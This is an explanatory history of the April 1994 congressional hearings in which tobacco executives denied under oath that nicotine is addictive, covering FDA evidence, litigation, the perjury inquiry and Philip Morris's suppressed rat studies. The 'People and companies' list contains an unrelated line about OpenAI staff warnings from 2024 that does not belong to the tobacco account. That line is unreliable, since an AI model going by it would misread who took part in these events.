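# Whistleblowers, leaked documents and the 1994 congressional tobacco hearings

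## What tobacco companies denied before 1994

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, under oath, that they did not believe nicotine is addictive. Within weeks, confidential files from one of those companies, Brown and Williamson, reached the press. They showed that the company's lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963. The files came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied them while working for one of the company's law firms. Several tobacco scientists also spoke out, and the best known was Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown and Williamson. Such people are usually called whistleblowers, which means present or former insiders who disclose what they believe is wrongdoing or danger in an organisation.

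Their disclosures had force because of what the companies had been telling the public, regulators and juries for forty years.

### The public position

The major tobacco companies began their denials in January 1954, soon after the first widely publicised studies linking smoking to lung cancer, when they bought space in more than 400 newspapers to dispute the evidence. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, found the companies still contending that nobody had proved that smoking causes any disease. At the time, the Surgeon General, the federal government's senior spokesman on public health, attributed more than 300,000 premature deaths a year to smoking. George Newton, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds's parent company, would not even grant that smoking is dangerous, telling Levin he was "conceding that people…are aware of the claimed risks."

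The companies avoided calling smoking an addiction. They said people smoked for "pleasure" and that nicotine supplied "satisfaction" or "strength". Industry lawyers pointed out that 35 million Americans had quit since 1964, most of them without clinical help, and asked whether a jury would really put cigarettes in the same class as heroin. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) describes a more technical argument that Philip Morris made to a drug abuse advisory committee in 1994. The company said scientists had never agreed on what addiction is. It argued that, by the traditional criteria, an addictive drug must intoxicate as well as produce tolerance and withdrawal, and that smoking was not addictive because it did not intoxicate.

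The companies also denied marketing to children, and several executives did so again at the April hearing, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998). Sales figures cast doubt on the denial by R.J. Reynolds, which had begun advertising Camel cigarettes with a cartoon animal, Joe Camel. In a 2000 report, the U.S. Surgeon General cited a California court's figures, which put Camel's share of teenage smokers at about 0.5 per cent in 1988, before the campaign, and between 25 and 33 per cent in 1992. Camel's sales to teenagers rose from $6 million to $476 million. Other sources put the increase lower, though still substantial. These figures could not prove that the company had meant to reach teenagers, so it could continue to deny this as long as its marketing plans stayed secret.

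### From "habituation" to "addiction"

Tobacco companies that denied smoking caused cancer were contradicting the government from 11 January 1964, when a committee advising Surgeon General Luther Terry concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and probably in women too. But the same committee gave the industry an argument about addiction that it could use for decades. Its chapter *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco* classed tobacco use under the milder of two World Health Organization (WHO) definitions.

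| | Addiction | Habituation | The committee's view of tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | An overpowering need to continue | A desire without compulsion | Compulsive in some heavy smokers, from psychological causes |
| Dose | A tendency to increase it | Little or no such tendency | Self-limiting, because too much nicotine makes the smoker ill |
| Dependence | Psychological and generally physical | Some psychological, no physical, hence no withdrawal syndrome | Psychological only, with mild and inconsistent symptoms on stopping |
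| Harm | To the individual and to society | Mainly to the individual, if any | Mainly to the individual |

The committee's reasoning was partly social. Psychiatrists then generally traced addiction to serious personality defects, and the committee did not think this was true of everyone who used tobacco, coffee and tea. It added that calling smoking a habituation did not mean that smokers could easily stop, which was of little help to lawyers defending tobacco companies.

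According to Elias and colleagues, an eminent pharmacologist with undisclosed ties to the tobacco industry persuaded the rest of the committee to adopt the WHO definitions. Those definitions were standard, so it is hard to judge how much the ties mattered. But other views were available. Mars and Ling note that Britain's Royal College of Physicians had referred to tobacco addiction in 1962.

The WHO abandoned the distinction between habituating and addictive drugs later in 1964. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Introduction, Overview, Summary, and Conclusions* (1988), the opening chapter of the Surgeon General's report on nicotine, the distinction had produced odd results. Cocaine and amphetamines had counted as merely habituating, although people could become as attached to cocaine as to morphine, and harm to individual users generally harmed society too.

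The Surgeon General's 1988 report used a different test for drug dependence, a term it treated as equivalent to addiction. Three things were enough to establish dependence: highly controlled or compulsive use, a mood-altering effect on the brain, and the drug's capacity to reinforce the behaviour of taking it. Tolerance and physical dependence became supporting evidence. Intoxication, on which Philip Morris would later base its argument, was not a criterion. The Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes and other forms of tobacco are addicting, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes involved resemble those of heroin and cocaine addiction.

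The evidence had changed as well as the definition. Much of it came from self-administration experiments, which test whether an animal will work, for example by pressing a lever, to receive a drug. With very few exceptions, animals will work for drugs that are highly addictive in people and not for others. In March 1994 David Kessler, the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Congress that laboratory animals will voluntarily dose themselves with nicotine, and that they take less of it when researchers block its action in the brain (*Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, 1994). The second result is the important one because it links the lever-pressing to nicotine itself.

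Scientists still disagree about how much of smoking nicotine explains. *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, a commentary on the Surgeon General's 2010 report, rejects the claim that nicotine is the drug that causes the addiction. Elias and colleagues observe that most specialists now think surroundings and social cues matter at least as much as nicotine's pharmacology. None of this supports the companies' public position that smokers were not addicted at all.

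### Why smokers lost in court

Smokers and their families had been suing tobacco companies since 1954. By 1987 they had brought nearly 300 cases, and the companies had paid nothing in any of them. Most never reached a jury. Levin reports that of nearly 150 suits that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only ten or fifteen produced a verdict or a judge's ruling, and in most of the others the plaintiffs gave up. The companies wanted plaintiffs to give up, so they made each case as expensive as they could and never offered a settlement, as *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes.

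When cases reached a jury, the companies argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it, a defence known as assumption of risk. This was in tension with their claim that no risk had been proved, and Richard Daynard, a law professor who supported the plaintiffs, called the combination a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense". Juries still accepted the argument. Levy (1997), a critic of the later suits against the industry, attributed the industry's unbroken record in court to juries' repeated finding that smokers are responsible for their own behaviour.

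The warning on cigarette packets strengthened the companies' legal defence. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had drafted a notice stating that smoking may cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it in 1965 with the milder "may be hazardous to your health" and barred the states from requiring anything more. Companies then argued that the official warning was legally adequate. In 1992 the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in a case about Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), the ruling meant that the labelling law of 1969 shielded the companies from claims that their advertising had failed to warn. The Court still allowed claims that a company had deliberately deceived its customers. A jury had awarded Cipollone's husband $400,000, but an appeal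 court overturned the award, according to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*. The first smoker to collect on a verdict against a cigarette company won it in 1996 and was paid in 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*.

Addiction weakened the companies' defence that smoking was a free choice, because a person who cannot stop is not choosing freely. A memo that Elias and colleagues quote from the files of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". None of the official warnings mentioned addiction, even after Congress rewrote them in 1984.

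Any plaintiff could present medical testimony about addiction, but so far it had not been enough. Proof that a company had known more than it told its customers would fit the kind of claim the Supreme Court had left open. It would also weaken the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke, since, as FindLaw puts it, a choice based on misinformation is no real choice. Any such proof would be in the companies' files.

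Discovery was the only formal way for a plaintiff's lawyer to get internal information from a tobacco company. In this stage of a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and can question witnesses in depositions, which are taken under oath, before trial and outside the courtroom. By 1987 some plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained tens of thousands of company papers this way. The companies claimed that the papers held trade secrets, and courts kept many of them under seal. The public could expect to see them only if a case came to trial.

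Other papers were unavailable even to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot properly hide a laboratory result just by copying it to counsel. But an outsider who has never seen the document has trouble showing that the company did this. Many of the people who had read the files or done the experiments had signed confidentiality agreements, contracts that forbid present or former employees to reveal company information. Anyone who broke one could expect the company to sue.

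### Kessler's letter and the March testimony

The FDA had a similar problem because it believed it had to show what the tobacco companies intended. Congress had excluded tobacco from the main laws on consumer products, hazardous substances and controlled drugs, but had not expressly excluded it from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That act defines a drug partly as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency had long held that cigarettes sold for "smoking pleasure" fell outside this definition unless the maker meant them to act on the body. Kessler later explained, in remarks that CancerNetwork reported, that even near-universal scientific agreement that nicotine is addictive did not settle the question of intent.

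On 25 February 1994 Kessler wrote to the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, an anti-smoking alliance, that the agency was reconsidering. Its two premises, as Benowitz described them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year, were that the vast majority of users take tobacco for nicotine's drug effects and to sustain an addiction, and that manufacturers control nicotine levels to maintain that addiction. Kessler did not yet claim authority over cigarettes, and he had reason not to. A drug must be safe and effective to stay on the market, and cigarettes are plainly not safe, so calling them drugs would logically lead to a ban, which Congress had never voted for. Kessler wanted Congress to give direction first. The press was less careful, and Usborne reported in the London *Independent* that the agency claimed companies were adding extra nicotine to keep their customers addicted. Three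 days after the letter, the ABC television network broadcast its own allegations about nicotine.

Kessler set out the evidence on 25 March before the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Much of it came from patents. The industry held eight for adding nicotine to tobacco, five for adding it to filters, wrappers and other parts, and eight for extracting it. One described how to raise the nicotine in a tobacco blend from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent. Another covered adding nicotine with an organic acid that masked its harshness. FDA chemists had also tested three varieties of one brand and found the highest concentration of nicotine in the one with the lowest advertised yield.

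Kessler answered in advance the explanations the companies were likely to give. They might say they were only replacing nicotine lost when they turned stems and scraps into usable sheet, but the patents went well beyond replacement. They might appeal to the official FTC yield figures, but no FTC rule stopped them from cutting or removing nicotine. They might call nicotine a flavouring, but an R.J. Reynolds book on flavouring tobacco listed around a thousand flavourings and did not include nicotine.

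Alexander Spears, the chief operating officer of Lorillard, answered for the industry the same day, testifying that the company did not set nicotine levels for particular brands. Waxman later read this statement into the Congressional Record (1995). The industry usually said that nicotine levels follow tar levels, so a cigarette with less tar also has less nicotine. Kessler had evidence against this. In his figures, the ratio of nicotine to tar was highest in the cigarettes with the least tar.

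The FDA had strong evidence of what tobacco companies were able to do, but its evidence of their intent was thin. Kessler told the subcommittee that patents do not necessarily reveal what happens in a factory and that the agency did not yet have all the evidence it needed on intent. The most revealing item in the testimony was a 1972 document in which a Philip Morris research supervisor invited colleagues to see each packet of cigarettes as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". Both the FDA and smokers' lawyers needed more internal documents of this kind.

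On 30 March a speaker told Philip Morris's board that the most serious concern was the effect of the bad publicity on jurors, according to the text in SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board*.

The next day Waxman's subcommittee wrote to Lorillard announcing a further hearing, this time with the chief executives. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony* says they attended under subpoena, a legally binding order to appear. In the transcript that PBS published, Lorillard's chief executive, Andrew Tisch, mentioned the letter but not a subpoena, and said he was pleased to have the opportunity. Either way, the subcommittee had the power to compel them, because a House subcommittee can issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. It can also put witnesses under oath. A witness who knowingly lies about something material risks prosecution for perjury,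 and one who refuses to come risks a contempt vote by the full House, which can also lead to prosecution. A subcommittee cannot award damages or fine a company, but it can question witnesses in public without waiting for a lawsuit, and a company cannot ask a judge to seal answers that have already been televised.

### People and companies

- Brown and Williamson, of Louisville, Kentucky, was the third-largest US cigarette maker in 1994 and belonged to British American Tobacco (BAT).
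- Merrell Williams was an ailing smoker whom one of Brown and Williamson's law firms had hired to help catalogue its documents, as Frontline's *A Package from Mr. Butts* relates.
- Jeffrey Wigand was Brown and Williamson's former head of research. The television network CBS recorded an interview with Wigand and then held it back.
- Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele had studied nicotine in rats for Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker.
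- R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, was the second-largest. One of its former managers talked to ABC and the FDA without giving a name in public.
- Henry Waxman chaired the House subcommittee until the end of 1994, and David Kessler ran the FDA.
- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced public warnings from its own present and former staff from 2024 onwards.

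## The hearing of 14 April 1994

Henry Waxman opened the hearing soon after 9 a.m. by calling it historic, because the chief executives of the country's tobacco companies had never before testified together to Congress. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, Waxman told them that cigarettes were "the single most dangerous consumer product ever sold" and killed as many Americans each day as the crash of two full jumbo jets. He said that companies selling aspirin, cars or soda could not suppress evidence that their products were dangerous, and that he meant to hold tobacco companies to the same standard. The subcommittee was about to act on a bill, which Waxman supported, to restrict smoking in public places.

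Waxman pointed out a pamphlet on the table that explained the witnesses' rights. He reminded them that they could consult a lawyer and asked whether anyone objected to testifying under oath, and nobody did. The executives stood with the colleagues they had brought to help with technical questions, raised their right hands and swore to tell the truth.

### The seven answers

Each executive had about ten minutes for an opening statement. Thomas Sandefur of Brown and Williamson chose not to read his aloud. Waxman then questioned three of the others about disease. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds rejected the Surgeon General's estimate that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Waxman asked him whether smoking caused heart disease, lung cancer and emphysema, and Johnston answered each time, "It may." Andrew Tisch of Lorillard stood by a deposition in which he had said he did not believe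 that smoking causes cancer. Waxman asked whether he understood how isolated this made him from the scientific community, and Tisch replied, "I do, sir." William Campbell of Philip Morris said that any relationship between cigarettes and cancer had "yet to be proven".

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, questioned them next. He asked each witness in turn to answer yes or no: "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" Frontline gives the answers in this order.

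| Witness | Company | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| William Campbell | Philip Morris | "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." |
| James Johnston | R.J. Reynolds | "Congressman, cigarettes and nicotine clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction." He added: "There is no intoxication." |
| Joseph Taddeo | U.S. Tobacco | "I don't believe that nicotine or our products are addictive." |
| Edward Horrigan | Liggett | "I believe nicotine is not addictive." |
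| Andrew Tisch | Lorillard | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Thomas Sandefur | Brown and Williamson | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Donald Johnston | American Tobacco | "And I, too, believe that nicotine is not addictive." |

This is a rough transcript with several names misspelled. In another version, *Testimony of the 7 CEOs of Big Tobacco* on Jeffrey Wigand's website, Tisch answers before Horrigan, and James Johnston uses the singular "definition", but the two versions agree in substance. The official record is the first part of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Regulation of tobacco products* (1995).

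James Johnston was the only witness who did not phrase his answer as a belief. Wyden cut him short with "We'll take that as a no", then told the others that he thought each of them believed nicotine was not addictive and that he just wanted it for the record. The remaining five more or less repeated his words. Wyden had got every company to commit itself under oath and in front of television cameras. But he had asked what the executives believed rather than what their companies' research had found, which would make prosecution difficult.

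### The arguments about addiction

The executives had already explained in their opening statements why they thought smokers were not addicts, mostly by comparing smoking with ordinary pleasures. Campbell pointed out that few people seem to enjoy coffee without caffeine, and asked whether that made coffee drinkers drug addicts. James Johnston said that people who give up coffee can suffer a well-documented physical withdrawal syndrome and that soft-drink makers routinely add caffeine to their products, yet nobody wanted the FDA to regulate cola as a drug. By Kessler's definition, he argued, most people who drink coffee, cola or tea would be addicts.

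Waxman replied that the difference between cigarettes and Twinkies, snack cakes that Johnston had used as a comparison, was death. That is a good reason to regulate cigarettes more strictly than cakes, but it does not address whether smokers are addicted. A better answer is that even if Johnston was right about caffeine, it hardly follows that people cannot become dependent on cigarettes. Johnston also complained that critics had stretched the word "addictive" to cover video games and television. Some people may have done so, but the Surgeon General's 1988 test applied only to drugs.

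Several of the executives noted that more than 40 million Americans had stopped smoking. About 90 per cent of them had done so without outside help or, as Horrigan put it, without the Betty Ford Clinic. The figure shows that smokers can stop, but not how hard they find it, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. By the executives' own estimates, 45 to 50 million Americans still smoked. Waxman, a former smoker, said he had needed several attempts to quit. Campbell had taken the figure from the Surgeon General's 1988 report, which concluded that cigarettes are addictive, so the Surgeon General evidently saw no contradiction between the figure and that conclusion. Johnston conceded that smoking was habit-forming for some people and that some found it difficult to quit.

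The executives also argued that cigarettes do not intoxicate. Johnston asked subcommittee members whether they would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked a cigarette or one who had just drunk a couple of beers or snorted cocaine. His example is about impairment, but a drug can be very hard to give up even if it does not impair the user.

Johnston spent much of his time on a different argument, that the "anti-smoking industry" wanted to bring back prohibition indirectly, through higher taxes, advertising bans and FDA regulation. He challenged any member who thought cigarettes too dangerous to sell to stand up and vote for a ban. Taxing cigarettes is far from prohibiting them, but Johnston had a point about FDA regulation, since Kessler had acknowledged that classing cigarettes as drugs would logically lead to their removal from the market.

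### Adding nicotine and controlling it

The executives had come mainly to answer Kessler's testimony of 25 March, and they had a good case against the narrow charge that they added nicotine to cigarettes. They admitted adding traces. Some flavourings contained tobacco extract, and federal rules required the alcohol that carried the flavourings to contain a little nicotine to make it undrinkable. Donald Johnston put the nicotine from the alcohol at three to five parts per million by weight, in tobacco that was naturally 2 to 2.5 per cent nicotine. The alcohol therefore supplied at most about one part in four thousand of the nicotine in the blend.

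Kessler had also discussed the process of making usable sheet from stems and scraps. All the companies that described it said that it reduced nicotine. Campbell said that Philip Morris lost 20 to 25 per cent of the nicotine in this tobacco and did not replace it. Philip Morris held more than 600 patents and had used only about a quarter of them. Campbell said that, of the patents Kessler cited, the company had used only those for reducing nicotine, and Kessler had no proof to the contrary.

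A company can control nicotine without adding any, by choosing tobacco that has more or less of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* reports that all the executives acknowledged under questioning that they could adjust nicotine concentrations by blending different tobaccos, and that their companies blended tobaccos to suit different tastes. Alexander Spears of Lorillard, who had testified in March that his company did not set nicotine levels for particular brands, now agreed that smokers would get different concentrations "depending on the blending process". His two statements could both be true if Lorillard chose its blends for taste and accepted whatever nicotine came with them. James Johnston said, "We do not manipulate nicotine to addict smokers", which denies a motive. Since the companies could control nicotine, the dispute was about why they chose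 the levels they did.

Campbell offered an explanation for one of Kessler's most suggestive findings, that low-tar cigarettes had more nicotine in proportion to their tar. Filters remove tar more efficiently than nicotine, he said, so the ratio rises as the yields of both fall, and a smoker of a low-tar brand still gets far less nicotine from each cigarette. This explanation was plausible and innocent, but it was hard to reconcile with Tisch's assurance the same morning that "nicotine levels follow tar levels". It also did not explain why, in one brand, FDA chemists had found the highest concentration of nicotine in the variety with the lowest advertised yield, since a filter does not change the nicotine content of the tobacco itself.

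Campbell's best evidence of good faith was Next, a nearly nicotine-free brand that had failed commercially. Philip Morris had spent more than $300 million developing a way to take nicotine out of tobacco, starting from the process its coffee company used for decaffeination. "We gambled $300 million and lost," Campbell said. The argument was that a company intent on hooking smokers would not have made that investment. It does show that Philip Morris was willing to sell a cigarette with almost no nicotine if people would buy it. James Johnston added that an anti-smoking coalition had responded to Next by asking the FDA to ban it, which supported his complaint that the industry could do nothing right.

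But Next also showed that Philip Morris could remove almost all the nicotine from a cigarette, so the nicotine in its other brands was there by choice. William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, wrote in a 1966 report that a cigarette without nicotine "would almost certainly fail", because it could neither satisfy habitual smokers nor create new ones. The government later used the report in court, and *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2004), a judge's opinion in that case, quotes the passage. Next did fail, as Dunn's theory predicted, but this does not prove that smokers smoke for nicotine, because they may also have disliked the taste.

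Taddeo faced different allegations because U.S. Tobacco made snuff, not cigarettes. Witnesses in March had accused the company of selling to children and of leading users from mild starter products to stronger ones. They also cited a research document about "creating and maintaining dependence". Taddeo said that independent researchers at Pennsylvania State University had written the document, that several companies had paid for the work between 1978 and 1981, and that the researchers had published their results. He denied that U.S. Tobacco had any strategy of "graduating" its customers. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 1985 newsletter, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quoted in 1998, in which the company called one brand "the introductory product" and looked forward to "establishing a normal graduation process".

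### Complaints about the hearing and the demand for files

The executives thought the hearing was unfair. Waxman had held a press conference the day before, and Tisch complained that he had used it to make serious accusations about Lorillard and about Spears personally. Lorillard had asked for a separate slot for Spears to reply, but Waxman's staff had refused, so Spears could speak only in whatever was left of Tisch's time or during questions. At the hearing, Tisch tried to give his time to Spears. Waxman would not let him, saying "this is our chance to hear from you", and Tisch gave in, saying "you're the boss." Campbell called the hearing "theater bordering on circus", and Horrigan said he was appalled by how it was conducted.

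They had some grounds for complaint. Waxman and Wyden interrupted answers and demanded a yes or no when the witnesses wanted to qualify their replies, and Waxman once spoke for so long that Campbell asked, "Is there a question, sir?" But the subcommittee let every executive make a statement and entered the full written versions in the record. It also gave Campbell and James Johnston five extra minutes at the request of Thomas Bliley, its senior Republican. Bliley represented a tobacco-growing part of Virginia and said he would be damned if his constituents were "sacrificed on the altar of political correctness".

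Apart from the executives' seven answers, the most useful thing the subcommittee got from them was a promise of documents. Kessler had accused Philip Morris of suppressing a study in which rats dosed themselves with nicotine. Campbell disputed this. He said the scientist had published related work and the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive. Several members then pressed the companies to hand over all their animal research, including notes, internal memoranda and other data. The Los Angeles Times reported that the executives agreed reluctantly. James Johnston refused to hand over anything "proprietary", meaning trade secrets, until members threatened him with a subpoena. Waxman told him, "You will submit the data."

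### What the executives meant by "addiction"

Mars and Ling (2008) trace James Johnston's "classic definition" of addiction to the World Health Organization's 1957 definition of drug addiction, which included intoxication. Johnston's answer was defensible by that definition, but he did not mention that the definition had been out of date for thirty years.

Even in 1964, the older definition of addiction did not match what doctors meant by the word in conversation. Charles LeMaistre, who served on the Surgeon General's advisory committee that year, told Mars and Ling that most of his colleagues thought smoking was addictive, meaning that smokers had an overpowering need for it and some could not stop. But they felt they could not depart from the WHO's classification. Jack Henningfield, a scientist who often testified for smokers, accepted that under the old criteria, whether smoking was addictive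 depended on how much weight one gave to intoxication.

Philip Morris kept using a version of the old definition after the hearing. Cathy Ellis, the research director who had accompanied Campbell, repeated it in a letter to Waxman in May 1994 and added that the effects would have to impair a smoker's free choice. The addition is revealing because, according to SourceWatch, the company's counsel had warned its board in March that jurors might think differently about "the issues of addiction and choice" if Kessler declared nicotine addictive.

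None of this proves that the executives disbelieved what they said, since people often sincerely believe what it suits them to believe. But science seems to have had little to do with the companies' eventual change of position. Liggett admitted in March 1997 that smoking was addictive, and Philip Morris followed publicly in October 1999. Company scientists who testified as expert witnesses changed their views at about the same time as their employers. Donald DeBethizy of R.J. Reynolds denied in 1997 that nicotine was addictive and accepted in 2000 that it was, under "the definition that's commonly used today". Richard Carchman, a former research vice president at Philip Morris, answered "Nothing" when a lawyer asked him what had changed scientifically between 1994 and 2000 on whether cigarettes were addictive.

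Politicians wanted the chief executives themselves to take back the 1994 testimony. After Liggett's admission, Wyden, by then a senator, and the American Medical Association called for new hearings (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids in Call for New* (1997)). In June 1997 Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that executives would have to come and "admit that they now know that nicotine is addictive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*.

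The chief executives of five tobacco companies appeared before the House Commerce Committee on 29 January 1998. None of the seven who testified in 1994 was among them, because none was still a chief executive. The turnover alone is not evidence that anyone lost a job over the testimony, but it made it easier for the new chiefs to give different answers. Nautilus' *When Tobacco Execs Finally Admitted That Smoking Kills* (2026) recounts that several of them, including Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, answered yes when members asked whether nicotine was addictive and whether smoking caused disease.

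Some of the new answers were still heavily qualified. Geoffrey Bible, the head of Philip Morris's parent company, told Congress that nicotine was "behaviorally" addictive but not "pharmacologically" so. When questioned about this at a trial in Minnesota, Bible said he had relied on Ellis, who had told him that nicotine had "mild pharmacological effects". The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco head says ideas of addiction have changed* quotes him trying to explain what that meant: "I've just taken some Sudafed and I think that's mild." Bible accepted the word "addictive" but still denied the Surgeon General's main point, that smokers are addicted to a drug.

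### The perjury inquiry

Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former prosecutor, thought the executives had committed a crime. In May 1994 he and other members of Congress asked the Justice Department to look at the evidence, and in December he sent Attorney General Janet Reno a long memo setting out the case for prosecution. He asked her to convene a grand jury. He told reporters that tobacco companies "should not be allowed to get away with many of the lies" they had told (Deseret News' *Criminality Demo Seeks Investigation* (1994)).

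The published extracts, *Meehan Memo* (Meehan, 1994), quote the federal perjury law, under which a witness commits perjury by willfully stating under oath, on a material matter, something that he "does not believe to be true". The penalty was up to five years in prison. The prosecution has to prove that the particular executive believed nicotine was addictive when he swore that he did not. Showing that nicotine is addictive, or even that a company's scientists had said so for decades, is not enough.

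It is very difficult to prove what an executive believed. By late 1994 the public had seen the 1963 memo in which Brown and Williamson's lawyer called nicotine addictive, but a memo by one man is weak evidence of what another believed thirty-one years later. A British report from 1964, which Meehan gave the Justice Department in October 1996, had the same weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Paper Details U.S. Anti-Smoking Defense*, it recorded that the president of Liggett's predecessor company firmly believed people smoked for the nicotine. Horrigan, who ran Liggett in 1994, could say that he had never seen the report or that he disagreed with it. James Johnston had an even better defence, because he had said only that nicotine did not meet a definition of addiction, and that was true of at least one definition. The best evidence against an executive would be a witness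 who had heard him say the opposite in private. Wigand eventually testified against Sandefur, one of the seven, and accused him of lying.

In addition to the perjury allegation, Meehan argued that all seven executives, their companies and many of their lawyers, lobbyists and suppliers might be guilty of fraud, false advertising, conspiracy, racketeering and making false statements to the government. His memo cited court decisions in which judges had let juries infer an intent to defraud from the nature of the scheme or from a reckless disregard for the truth. So an executive who had taken care never to find out whether nicotine was addictive would probably be safe from a perjury charge, but might not be safe from a fraud charge. Waxman had made much the same complaint at the hearing when he told the executives, "I think you have an obligation to know."

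The Justice Department was slow to take an interest. Prosecutions for lying to Congress were rare, and in July 1995 a department spokesman said the most recent concerned 1986 testimony about the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales. By then the department had convened one grand jury in New York and was likely to convene a second in Washington to consider whether the executives had lied. Philip Morris called the accusations of perjury and fraud "wholly without merit" (Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Industry Faces New Probe* (1995)). In September 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry* reported that prosecutors were now looking for a pattern of misleading statements to Congress and government agencies, and had subpoenaed about a dozen tobacco employees. The same newspaper's *U.S. Declines to File Charges in Tobacco Probe* reported that perjury was still part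 of the investigation that December.

By 1998 the Justice Department had given up on perjury charges, although its task force had more than a dozen lawyers and about as many full-time FBI agents. *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, Bergman and Zill's report for Frontline, explained that it was difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief". Prosecutors were now concentrating on factual claims, especially what Brown and Williamson had told the FDA about additives and a high-nicotine tobacco plant. A lie about the plant would be much easier to prove, because documents and witnesses could show whether it existed and who paid for it. A biotechnology firm that had worked on the plant pleaded guilty to a minor charge and cooperated, and the department warned Brown and Williamson and several of its executives that it might indict them.

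The investigators also found few people inside the companies who would talk, and one veteran told Bergman and Zill that "we get more informants from the Mafia". They were running out of time as well, because the law gave them five years from the April 1994 hearing to bring charges over it. Robert Blakey, a law professor who had written RICO, the federal racketeering law, argued that using it would relax the deadline and let prosecutors include the industry's conduct over several decades. The department's fraud section rarely used RICO and declined to use it here.

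On 22 September 1999 the Justice Department closed the criminal investigation without indicting anyone. The same day it filed a civil suit against the largest cigarette companies, which it announced in *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (Department of Justice, 1999). The suit used the civil provisions of RICO and treated the executives' testimony as part of a scheme by the companies to deceive the public. Because the companies were the defendants, the government could compare what the chief executives had said with what the companies' scientists, lawyers and managers had written, and largely avoid having to prove what the executives privately believed.

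The companies tried to have these claims thrown out before trial, arguing that the executives had merely given opinions, that the First Amendment protected their statements, and that witnesses before Congress have absolute immunity from civil suits. In July 2004, Judge Gladys Kessler rejected all three arguments as reasons to avoid a trial. She held that legislative witnesses are immune only from defamation suits and that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. The parties disputed whether the companies had knowingly made false denials about nicotine, and she left that question of fact for the trial.

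## Scientists from Philip Morris and a source at R.J. Reynolds

On 28 April 1994, two weeks after the chief executives testified that they did not believe nicotine is addictive, the same subcommittee heard from two scientists who had studied the question for Philip Morris. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele described experiments on rats that they had carried out at the company's research centre in Richmond, Virginia, in the early 1980s. Until that month, their contracts had forbidden them to discuss the work.

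### How the scientists became free to speak

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date when he joined Philip Morris in 1980. When FDA investigators approached him in about February 1994, he told them he was bound to secrecy, according to *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, prepared for the government's later civil suit against the industry.

The subcommittee learned of the research anyway on 25 March, when Kessler told it that a tobacco company had suppressed a study of nicotine in rats. According to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*, Herbert Barry, who had edited the journal that accepted the study, had kept quiet because he considered the matter confidential, but he confirmed the facts when the FDA and Waxman approached him. On 31 March Waxman released copies of the study to the press.

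Philip Morris now had to argue in public about a paper whose author could not respond. Campbell did so at the hearing on 14 April, where members also demanded the company's animal research. Under this pressure, Philip Morris released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements in time for the next hearing. The company had little to gain by refusing, because a private contract does not excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena, and holding the two men to their silence would have made the charge of suppression look true.

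### What the rats did

Philip Morris had hired DeNoble to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without raising heart rate and blood pressure. The company's chemists made modified versions of nicotine, called analogues, and DeNoble's group tested several hundred of them. To compare their rewarding effects with nicotine's, the group first needed a good way to measure how rewarding nicotine was to a rat.

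They ran a self-administration experiment. A surgeon placed a tube in a vein of each rat, and the researchers connected the tube to a pump and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more often, and kept pressing it until the nicotine was no longer available. When the researchers reduced the dose, the rats pressed more often, as one would expect if they were after the drug.

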